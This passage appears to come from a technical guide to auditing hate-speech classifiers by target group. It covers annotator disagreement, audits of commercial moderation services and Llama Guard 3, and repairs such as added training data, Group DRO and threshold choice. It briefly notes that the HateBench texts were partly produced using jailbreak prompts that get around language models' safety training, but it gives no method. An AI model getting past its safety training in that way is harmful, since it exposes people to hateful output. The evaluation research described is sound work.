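There are only two possible labels, so when three annotators split on a post, a model label that differs from the majority's matches the dissenter's. On split posts, the RoBERTa model's label matched the majority's 292 times and the dissenter's 293 times. But annotator disagreement can't explain most of the model's 720 errors, because 427 of them were on posts where all three annotators agreed.

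*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar gap on HateXplain, where three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. A BERT model was 80 percent accurate on posts where all three agreed and 58 percent accurate on the rest.

One possible cause of such a gap is that the split posts differ in content. Reclaimed slurs, which the RoBERTa model handles badly, were often contested before they entered COLD, so they may be more common among the split posts. Comparing split and unanimous posts within one category would remove that difference.

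Another possibility is that the text is hard and annotators waver. The size of this effect can be estimated from how often annotators contradict themselves. Suppose all annotators share one standard and each calls a given post offensive with probability *p*. Then

chance that one annotator's two answers differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

chance that three annotators split = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

If annotators split only because their own answers waver, splits would occur 1.5 times as often as a single annotator changes her answer. The three annotators who relabelled COLD posts for Palmer and colleagues changed their answers on offensiveness 10.7 percent of the time on average, which predicts splits on about 16 percent of posts. The actual share is 29 percent, so on this rough estimate, a little under half of the splits reflect lasting differences between annotators.

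Those differences may come from vague guidelines. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
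| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, although the annotators may still have disagreed with the rules.

The remaining explanation is that annotators really disagree about what counts as abuse. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58 percent of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. This makes careless reading less likely, since the annotators noticed many of the same words but judged them differently. However, two people guessing how to apply a vague definition would also highlight the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues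 acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish real disagreement from noise.

Some disagreements in the same data matter only for certain uses. In 43 percent of the test posts on which annotators disagreed, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". A platform that removes both kinds of post can merge the two labels, which eliminates these disagreements.

### How annotators affect a slice

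Consistent labels can still be skewed for one group. Suppose members of a targeted group consider 80 of 100 posts hateful, but the test set labels only 60 of those 80 as hateful.

| Classifier | Result on the test set | Result by the group's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the 60 | no errors | misses 20 of 80 hateful posts |
| Flags all 80 | wrongly flags 20 of 40 acceptable posts | no errors |

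The test ranks the first classifier higher. It hides that classifier's errors and charges the second with errors it did not make.

Annotators' attitudes can cause this kind of skew. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. The higher they scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. The effect was weaker but in the same direction in a second study with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ on posts in African American English. A panel balanced by race may therefore still lean heavily towards one set of attitudes.

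A classifier's scores can also agree more with some annotators than with others. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance. If it is real, Perspective would look better when evaluated against the first group's labels than against the second's.

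Members of a targeted group don't always see more hate than outsiders do. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 annotators, comparing people who shared an attribute with the target, such as religion or age group, with everyone else who had labelled the same posts. The two groups differed significantly for 16 of 29 attributes. People who shared the target's attribute labelled more posts hateful for ten of these attributes and fewer for six, and most differences were mild. Across all pairings of an annotator attribute with a target attribute, 46 percent showed a significant difference, though the significance threshold was a lenient 10 percent.

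In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three annotators from the targeted group and three from outside it label each of 6,822 texts about eight groups. The two panels disagreed on 27.5 percent of the texts. Some of this is noise, because agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47), so two panels from the same group would often disagree too. Noise is less likely to explain why the direction of the disagreements depended on the target. Outsiders saw more harm than the group did in texts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, and less in texts about Asian people.

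If outsiders label a test set, a classifier that perfectly matches the targeted groups' judgement will seem to miss abuse of women and to flag too many texts about Asian people. An analyst could mistake this for a bias in the classifier. Existing moderation tools also did badly on the targeted groups' labels, averaging 63.6 percent accuracy. About 60 percent of the texts are non-toxic, so flagging nothing would have been almost as accurate.

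### Finding out which is wrong

The first and easiest check is to read the errors. OLEA shows one example per slice, which can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. Someone who has not seen the gold labels or the classifier's output should judge perhaps 50 texts from the slice, including some on which the classifier and the label agree, because a mistake they share never appears among the errors. In Grace and colleagues' output, one error is on a post that the annotators labeled unanimously, a complaint that "illegals do take american jobs". The classifier marked it as not offensive, which looks like a real mistake. Another error is on a post that the annotators disagreed about, a friendly message containing a form of the n-word, and its label needs rechecking.

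The analyst next compares the definitions behind the training data, the test labels and the policy the classifier is supposed to enforce. The analyst lists the kinds of text whose label depends on the definition, such as insults to one person, and scores the classifier on those separately. If the classifier is a language model, the analyst can also add the definition behind the test labels to the prompt and recheck every slice.

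If the definitions match and the labels still look doubtful, members of the targeted group should relabel a sample, alongside some outsiders for comparison. Neither panel should see the old labels. Annotators need to be told who wrote each post, or at least asked who they assumed wrote it, because their judgment may depend on the author. For this reason, Chance and colleagues had annotators judge posts with slurs twice, once as if a group member had written them and once as if an outsider had. Agreement was low even when the author's group was stated, with an alpha of 0.18 for supposed members' posts and 0.15 for supposed outsiders' posts. Because members of a community disagree this much, a few of them can't provide a definitive label.

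Recruiting annotators with relevant personal experience may not change the labels by itself. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender and sexuality. Those recruited for relevant experience found the posts more relevant to their identity but did not rate them as more harmful. Annotators who first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their experience gave higher harm ratings (3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 without the conversation) and agreed with one another less. The conversation may have reminded them of things that matter to the judgement, or led them to guess the answer the researchers wanted. The lower agreement fits the first explanation better, but agreement was close to zero with or without the conversation.

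Asking a language model to play a member of the group is a poor substitute for asking real members. Giorgi and colleagues gave a model called Solar the attributes of each human annotator. Its labels differed significantly in only 3 percent of the pairings, compared with 46 percent for people. Where both showed a difference, the direction and strength of the model's difference were unrelated to those of the human one. Solar is a small model from before 2025, so a current one might do better, but it would first need the same comparison with real annotators.

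Relabelling is also hard on annotators, because they have to read abuse aimed at themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support. Palmer and colleagues added a paid break with an animal video after every 25 posts. Their annotators said the breaks helped, though nobody measured the effect.

The last check is to score the classifier against several annotators instead of one majority vote. For each post, the analyst takes the share of annotators who chose the classifier's label, and then averages these shares over the slice. On COLD, even a perfect classifier could not reach 100 percent, because it can match only two of the three annotators on a split post:

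(1,431 + 585 × 2/3) / 2,016 ≈ 90%

The RoBERTa model scores 64 percent by this measure, so it can still improve considerably before disagreement becomes the limit. The analyst should also calculate the score separately for annotators from the targeted group. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that a majority vote hides the views of people who are rare among annotators, such as older adults judging posts about ageing. If a dataset has too few annotators from the targeted group, a model can estimate their ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicted them 22 percent better than a baseline that ignored differences between annotators. The analyst can use these predictions to choose which posts to relabel, but not as a substitute for real ratings.

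### One definition or many judgements

Whoever runs these checks still has to choose what the labels should represent. Röttger and colleagues call annotation prescriptive if annotators apply one written definition and descriptive if they give their own views.

The case for prescriptive labels is that a platform has to enforce one policy, and testing whether a classifier follows that policy requires labels that follow it too. Disagreement between annotators then means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, and the team can fix either problem. People can also criticise a written rule, which they can't do with crowd workers' unstated opinions. The main objection is that whoever writes the rule decides whose view of harm counts, and high agreement may only mean that annotators have repeated the writer's blind spots. Including people from targeted groups in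 the drafting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because no guidelines cover every post and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement.

Supporters of descriptive labels argue that disagreement about abuse is information. Muhumuza and colleagues object that a majority vote presents a contested judgement as fact, and that models trained on it learn to be too certain. When their BERT model was wrong about a post that annotators had split between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71 percent. One reply is that a moderator must eventually keep or remove the post, but a platform can still use the distribution of opinions, for example by sending contested posts to human reviewers. The objection that a few annotators can't represent a population is harder to answer. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing one takes dozens or even hundreds of people per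 post.

Preserving individual labels in training has not solved the problem either. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a version of their model that learned each annotator's labels separately and averaged the predictions. On split posts it matched a minority view 30.7 percent of the time, up from 29.1 percent, but its accuracy against the majority fell from 58 to 55 percent. Averaging may have cancelled out much of what the model had learned about individual annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the line between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm, which they expect to reduce disagreement. *ModelCitizens* and *Activating the Annotator* both used five-point scales, but agreement was still low.

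Prescriptive labels, which annotators assign by following a rule, are the better basis for error rates in slice analysis, because recall and specificity depend on a fixed standard for what the classifier should flag. Individual judgements from the targeted group are better for finding out whether the rule itself fails that group. Labels decided by a majority vote of three annotators using a short definition serve neither purpose well, because they don't consistently follow a rule or show how opinion is divided.

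## Auditing moderation services and safety models by target group

Companies that sell moderation services rarely let outsiders inspect the model or its training data. An auditor can only send texts to the service and record the scores it returns. That is enough for most of the slice analysis described so far, but the auditor has to decide which scores count as hate and where to set the threshold. These decisions can change which group appears worst served.

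*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services by target group: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. The team sent about five million queries, all in English, and compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people, and women.

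The results describe the services as they were in 2024. The team ran the main tests in March and April, repeated them in June and July with consistent results, and finished analysing individual words in August. OpenAI has since deprecated its text-moderation model from that period, so when Becker and colleagues re-ran the HateBench study in 2026, they tested its successor, omni-moderation. They could still query Perspective.

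### Turning scores into errors

Hartmann's team used four datasets because services may handle open and veiled hate differently. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply a stereotype. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements, many of which attack a group without using slurs or naming it, such as the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

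The auditor then has to map each service's categories to the labels in the datasets. Perspective scores attributes such as "identity attack" and "insult", while Google's 16 categories include "Health", "Politics" and "Religion & belief", which describe topics rather than abuse. Hartmann and colleagues kept the categories that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them. Adding a category under this rule can only increase the number of flags, so a poorly chosen one makes a service appear to flag too much.

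Balancing hateful and harmless texts within each group keeps prevalence from distorting the comparison. The team reports doing this for all four datasets. In a balanced set, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The Civil Comments results fit that, but the HateXplain accuracy and error rates published for all five services imply that about 59 percent of the texts were hateful. A service that flagged every text would therefore have been about 59 percent accurate.

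The last decision is which threshold to use. An auditor who wants to know what happens on a particular platform should use that platform's threshold. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on the test set instead shows what the service could achieve, but somewhat overstates how well it would perform on new texts.

### Implicit hate and false flags

For each service and dataset, the table gives the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

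| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| Google | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |
| Microsoft | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
| OpenAI | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | 33 / 6 |
| Perspective | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |

The 33 percent figure for OpenAI's classifier on ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because the reported accuracy of 70.3 percent on balanced classes implies that the classifier missed about 54 percent of the hate.

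All five services missed more hate on the two implicit datasets than on the two explicit ones. Google missed the least on SBIC, but it also flagged half of the harmless posts there.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective and Microsoft handle implicit hate worst. That is a fair reading at the thresholds they used, but the two services seem to have different problems. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 83 percent, the second highest of the five services, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, but few of the scores were high enough to count as a flag. A platform could catch much more of this hate by lowering the threshold, though it would also flag some harmless statements. Microsoft's AUC was only 67 percent, so no threshold would have worked well.

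### Results by group

The team compared groups using pinned AUC. This metric has a weakness when prevalence is unequal, but that doesn't matter here because the classes are balanced. The table gives the ToxiGen results in percent, where 50 is no better than chance.

| Group | Texts | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 654 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
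| Black | 360 | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled | 882 | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Women | 202 | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish | 400 | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latinx | 470 | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 480 | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslim | 820 | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

For three of the groups, Google's scores were no use for telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Google flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

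Hartmann and colleagues urge Google to recalibrate the service, but the choice of categories might explain part of the result. Google did worst on text about disabled, Jewish and Muslim people, and its categories include "Health" and "Religion & belief". If the audit counted a high score in either category as hate, a neutral sentence about Judaism or disability could count as a false flag even though Google had correctly identified its topic. Re-running the comparison with only the "Toxic", "Insult" and "Derogatory" scores would test this.

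The group that services handle worst also depends on the dataset. Averaged over the five services, scores for LGBTQIA+ people were the lowest of any group on ToxiGen (67 percent) and Civil Comments (73 percent), but the highest on HateXplain (86 percent). One likely reason is that the hate speech in HateXplain is more explicit. An audit that used only HateXplain would have reported that the services handled this group best.

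### Swapping the group against a majority

Because texts about different groups also differ in wording, the team swapped identity terms as well. They paired each of 34 terms for the marginalised groups with a term for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They then scored the same sentence with each term and subtracted the marginalised group's score from the dominant group's. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06. A negative difference means the service rates the sentence as more hateful when it names the marginalised group.

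The test covered 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", so a single slice for LGBTQIA+ people would understate the problem with the common word "gay". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. On all services, the differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because other words had already raised the score close to its maximum.

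Terms for Latinx people often lowered the score, and terms for Asian people raised it little or not at all. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few attacks on these groups. But the comparison term was "white", which may itself raise scores. "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, slightly above the same sentence about Black people and well above the one about Asian people. *HateBench* found "whites" among the 15 most influential words for both Perspective and OpenAI's service. Comparing each group with several others, as Wang and Song did, makes the results less dependent on any one comparison term.

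Some pairs also differed in more than the group named. The list pairs "latino" with "white man", which adds a noun and makes the person's sex explicit. The test had almost no data on disabled people, because the templates had no suitable terms and HateXplain supplied only 31 sentences.

The researchers were puzzled that swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, because Google had wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false flags. Alternatively, the service may react to religion in general, which would give both sentences a high score and leave little difference between them. A swap between two religions can't detect a bias that affects both, so the auditor should also include a version with no religion, such as "Being tall is fun".

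### Finding the words behind the errors

Auditors can estimate how much each word contributes to a score by hiding words and querying the service again. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that calculates a word's average effect over different combinations of the other words. Suppose a service gives "gay pride" a score of 0.7, "gay" alone 0.4, "pride" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 if "pride" is hidden and by 0.6 if it is visible:

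contribution of "gay" = (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5

contribution of "pride" = (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2

The contributions add up to the full score of 0.7. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million combinations, so in practice the method samples some of them. Even with sampling, the team needed more than a million queries to analyze only the misclassified texts from two datasets, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft.

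Identity terms often contributed to false flags. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the five most influential terms were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "health" and "brave", contributed to missed hate. *HateBench* used a method that needs less computation, replacing one word at a time, and found that "gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's service and an open model called TweetHate. That test included both correct and incorrect predictions, so the influence of "gay" is not limited to misclassified texts.

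Two of the researchers sorted 928 false flags and 1,086 misses from the services by type of text. Counter-speech made up 6 to 9 percent of each service's false flags, and reclaimed language 0 to 10 percent. Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28 percent of the misses.

These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech. If counter-speech makes up 8 percent of the false flags but only 2 percent of the harmless texts, the service flags it four times as often as the average harmless text. If it also makes up 8 percent of the harmless texts, the service flags it at the average rate. HateCheck measures this rate directly, and in the original HateCheck tests, Perspective wrongly flagged more than 80 percent of the counter-speech.

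The researchers also disagreed with some of the gold labels. Depending on the service, they considered 2 to 13 percent of the supposed false flags hateful and 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses harmless. They were unsure about another 9 to 18 percent. Because they looked at the SHAP results while sorting the errors, the categories are not independent evidence of what the services react to.

### Llama Guard 3

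Chatbot developers often use safety models that they can run themselves, such as Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to screen users' prompts and a chatbot's answers. *PersonaHate* tested it on the HateBench dataset, which contains 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts covering 34 groups. Six language models generated the texts in response to prompts such as "Say something negative about" a group, sometimes after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Three of the dataset's creators labelled the texts.

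Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.5 percent overall, 92.8 percent on texts about Christians and 63.5 percent on texts about straight people. *PersonaHate* also gives precision and recall for six broad categories. Combined with its counts of hateful texts for each group, these figures are enough to calculate prevalence and the false positive rate.

| Category | Texts | Hateful | Hate missed | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
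|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 54% | 15% | 6% | 89.6 |
| Origin | 1,157 | 50% | 17% | 6% | 87.8 |
| Disability | 1,167 | 43% | 19% | 7% | 85.1 |
| Gender | 1,362 | 46% | 23% | 5% | 84.2 |
| Race | 1,578 | 43% | 21% | 8% | 83.4 |
| Sexuality | 911 | 38% | 27% | 8% | 78.3 |

Part of the 11-point gap in F1 between religion and sexuality comes from prevalence, which was highest for religion and lowest for sexuality. If 54 percent of the texts about sexuality had been hateful, as for religion, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 81 percent, so prevalence explains about 3 of the 11 points. The rest comes from differences in error rates, mostly in how often the model missed hateful texts.

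For Christians and straight people, *PersonaHate* gives only the F1 and the number of hateful texts, but these are enough to rule out prevalence as the main cause of the difference in scores. The dataset's design allowed at most 324 texts per group, and 103 of those about straight people were hateful, so the prevalence for that group was at least 32 percent. At that prevalence, the model's overall error rates would give an F1 of about 83 percent, almost 20 points above the actual score. Even if every text about Christians were hateful, the overall recall of 80.6 percent would give an F1 of 89 percent, below the actual 92.8. The model therefore did better than average on texts about Christians and worse on those about straight people.

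Different treatment of the two groups is only one possible reason. Perspective and GPT-5-mini also had their highest F1 scores on the texts about Christians, so those texts may simply be easy. Perspective did much better than Llama Guard 3 on the texts about straight people, with a macro F1 of 0.834, so those texts can't all be hard. The next step would be to compare recall and specificity for straight people and read the errors. Recall would still be fairly uncertain because it would rest on only 103 texts.

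### Perspective on texts about gay people

In the original HateBench study, Perspective did worst on texts about gay people, with a macro F1 of 0.667. It also scored lower on texts about lesbian and bisexual people than on texts about straight people. But on social media posts written by people, it scored higher on posts about gay people (0.804) than on posts about straight people (0.757). *HateBench* attributes the change to differences in vocabulary.

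The jailbreak prompts may be one source of those differences, because they included instructions to swear constantly. Profanity appeared in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 46 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts and 82 percent of GPT-3.5's. Few platforms receive many friendly messages full of swearing, so false flags on this dataset don't reliably predict false flags on ordinary posts.

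Becker and colleagues measured an overall F1 of 0.819 for Perspective, close to the original score of 0.821. But for texts about gay people, they report that Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts correctly and 508 harmless ones wrongly, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". By these counts, only about 15 percent of its flags on such texts were correct.

These counts can't be correct for a single group, because they add up to 595 flagged texts and the dataset has at most 324 texts per group. Becker and colleagues' extended dataset has 314 texts about gay people, of which about 175 are harmless. Either the slice includes duplicates or texts about other groups, or the texts were miscounted.

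Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the original study's results. They had chosen the threshold with the best overall F1 for each detector. A low threshold could produce more false flags, but it can't produce more false flags than the slice has texts. Until someone recounts the slice, its 508 false flags are not usable evidence about Perspective, and there is no need to explain them by prevalence or bias. The identity swaps and the lists of influential words better support the general concern about the word "gay".

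The labels in the extended dataset may also distort comparisons between groups. GPT-5-mini assigned most of them, and on the original dataset it matched human labels much less closely for texts about Asian people than for texts about Christians. A detector could therefore appear to do worse on texts about Asian people because their labels are worse. OpenAI's omni-moderation had the highest F1 on the extended dataset (0.891), but Becker and colleagues acknowledge that it may have benefited from labels assigned by another OpenAI model. On the original dataset, which has human labels, it scored 0.838, the same as the older model it replaced.

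### Gemma 3 and Qwen 3

Auditors of general-purpose language models also have to consider the prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with political personas, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian. The personas had a modest effect on hate speech detection compared with model size and the targeted group.

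Every group had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so prevalence can't explain the gap in AUC between hate against LGBTQ+ people and hate against women. The researchers describe this part of their work as a test of prompt sensitivity, not a complete fairness audit.

### What providers and platforms publish

Outside audits would matter less if providers published error rates for each group. Hartmann and colleagues compared the documentation of the five services in 2024 and found that Perspective's was by far the most informative. It covered intended uses, how to interpret scores and some performance results. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided no fairness evaluations. Google warned customers in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", but left them to choose their own thresholds.

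Even good documentation can make a model look better than it is. Perspective's model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model and its performance, reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out data. The audit found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Perspective's own developer had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. A useful model card would give recall and specificity for each target group on data from several sources, along with the threshold and the number of texts. Results for each safety category can't replace these figures, because a category can cover many groups. Llama Guard 3, for example, has one category for all hate, so its score combines every group.

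*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, examined offensive-speech detection in English, German and Italian. Some of the models flagged harmless English sentences such as "I am Muslim" and "I am Jewish". The agency had commissioned these models for the study, so the results show how easily such a bias can arise but don't measure the error rate of any commercial service.

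The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, with exceptions for small companies, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The language breakdown can reveal a classifier that works badly in Maltese, for example, but the law doesn't require a breakdown by target group. If attacks on disabled people make up 5 percent of the hate in a language and a classifier misses all of them, its recall for that language can still be 95 percent.

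The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this right doesn't extend to separate providers of moderation services such as Jigsaw, even though Jigsaw's parent company runs platforms that the Act covers. Auditors of those services still have to rely on ordinary customer access and work within the provider's query limits.

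## Repairing a weak slice and checking it on real posts

The best repair depends on why the slice is weak. A classifier trained on few examples of reclaimed slurs needs more of them. One that ranks posts well but scores everything about one group too high may only need a different threshold, and one that applies the wrong definition needs a clearer policy. If even members of the group disagree about a post, it may be best to have a person decide. Any of these repairs can make the classifier worse on slices where it worked before.

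### More training cases

The obvious repair is to add training examples of the kind the classifier gets wrong. *PersonaHate* tested this with machine-written texts on 12 groups that Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, handled badly. The table shows F1 in percent for three of the groups and the average for all 12.

| Group | No extra training | 2,000 texts about that group | 67,000 texts about 34 groups |
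|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on texts about the weak group helped every time, but training on the broad collection helped more. However, scores started very low, and even after targeted training the average F1 was below the 63 percent or so that would come from flagging every text in the whole test set. The broad collection was also over 30 times larger, so its advantage may come from its size as much as its variety.

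A second experiment used a different model, DeBERTa, and 2,000 texts in every condition. Average F1 over four datasets was 64.5 percent when one language model had written all the texts about one group, 70.8 percent when eight models had written them, and 72.6 percent when the texts also covered all 34 groups. The paper's prose gives a smaller total gain than its table, but its significance test matches the table. Variety therefore helps in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether 2,000 varied texts would help a weak group more than 2,000 texts about that group.

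Generating the texts cost only about $120 in fees and took 40 hours on a graphics processor, though labelling the full collection took another 80 hours. Further training on the new texts raised the average F1 of Cardiff-RoBERTa, an existing hate speech detector, from 78.5 to 79.0 percent. But it lowered the detector's F1 on Davidson's 2017 tweets from 90.8 to 84.6 percent, which is a more serious drawback than the time and money spent.

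Altering or duplicating existing examples takes even less effort but is riskier. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that oversampling, which adds extra examples of a rare class, cut a DistilBERT model's accuracy on implicit hate from 69.4 to 47.5 percent, and that altering the wording of existing texts cut it to 55.1 percent. The same kind of alteration raised a simple word-weighting model's accuracy on a merged dataset from 82.1 to 88.0 percent.

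Developers can also combine datasets that people have already labelled. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 36 English datasets, which took about a day on one processor. It beat models trained on each dataset separately on 14 of 17 tasks. On one of the other three, a basic test of hateful and offensive posts, macro F1 fell from 79.0 to 76.7 percent.

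### Training on HateCheck itself

HateCheck contains thousands of labelled examples of the things classifiers get wrong, so a developer might want to train on it. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on the Davidson or Founta tweets, then trained them further on part of HateCheck and tested them on held-out cases.

The experiment varied which cases were left out of the training data. HateCheck groups its 29 functionalities into 11 classes, such as negation, slur usage and counter-speech. In some runs, the models were trained on a random half of all the cases, while in others the training data left out one functionality, one target group or one whole class.

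| Left out of training | Versions | Accuracy on the held-out cases | p-value (Davidson, Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases only | 1 | rose | < 0.001, < 0.001 |
| One functionality | 29 | rose | < 0.001, < 0.001 |
| One target group | 7 | rose, by more | < 0.001, < 0.001 |
| One whole class | 11 | did not rise | 0.723, 0.174 |

New groups were the easiest because HateCheck uses the same sentences for every group. A model that has learned to flag an insult to Muslims needs to learn little more to flag the same insult to women. A new functionality is harder, but the training data still includes related ones. A model tested on "No Muslim deserves to die" may still have trained on hateful sentences that contain a negation. When the whole negation class was missing, training on the other classes did not help. Accuracy on held-out classes fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

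The further training also significantly lowered both models' macro F1 on held-out tweets from their original datasets. For example, one non-hateful tweet asked for a scholarship in words with spaces between the letters, and one model's probability for the correct label dropped from 98 to 1 percent. Every HateCheck case with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

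A developer who trained on half of HateCheck and tested on the other half would therefore report a successful repair, even though the classifier had become worse on tweets. A random split can't reveal the problem because both halves contain the same templates and shortcuts. Holding out whole classes gives a better idea of how the classifier will handle kinds of expression that nobody thought to include.

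Some of the damage may be avoidable. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on tweets first and HateCheck second, so the models could forget some of what they had learned from the tweets. Training on both together might reduce this, and adding harmless sentences with spaced-out letters would remove the shortcut of treating that spacing as a sign of hate. Larger models may respond differently from the BERT models of 2022.

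### Reweighting toward the worst group

Reweighting uses the existing training data but gives more importance to the slices with the most errors. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces those fixed proportions with the least favourable ones. In the notation of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), it solves

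min over *f* of max over λ of Σ *λg Lg*(*f*)

where *Lg*(*f*) is the loss of classifier *f* on group *g*, and the weights *λg* are at least zero and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst.

Suppose 90 percent of the training posts are ordinary and 10 percent contain reclaimed slurs, with losses of 0.20 and 0.90. A change to the classifier would make them 0.25 and 0.60:

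average loss before: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.270

average loss after: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.285

Ordinary training rejects this change because the average gets worse. Group DRO accepts it because the highest loss falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

Group DRO needs a slice label for every training post, and it makes mistakes in the gold labels more harmful. If a slice has a high loss because its gold labels are wrong, the method will put more weight on fitting those wrong labels, which is one reason to check the labels before attempting this repair.

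A good result for the worst group may also depend on what that group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compared several training methods on bird photographs. One method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own on the original test, but its performance fell by about 34.7 percent when the mix of species in the minority group changed. Similarly, a text classifier could improve on reclaimed uses of "queer" and "bitch" but still fail when users reclaim a different word.

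### Different thresholds for different groups

Changing a threshold needs no retraining. To choose one, a platform has to decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal. If a post has probability *q* of breaking the rules and a miss costs *c* times as much as a wrongful removal, leaving the post up has an expected cost of *cq* and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. Removal is therefore better when

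*q* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

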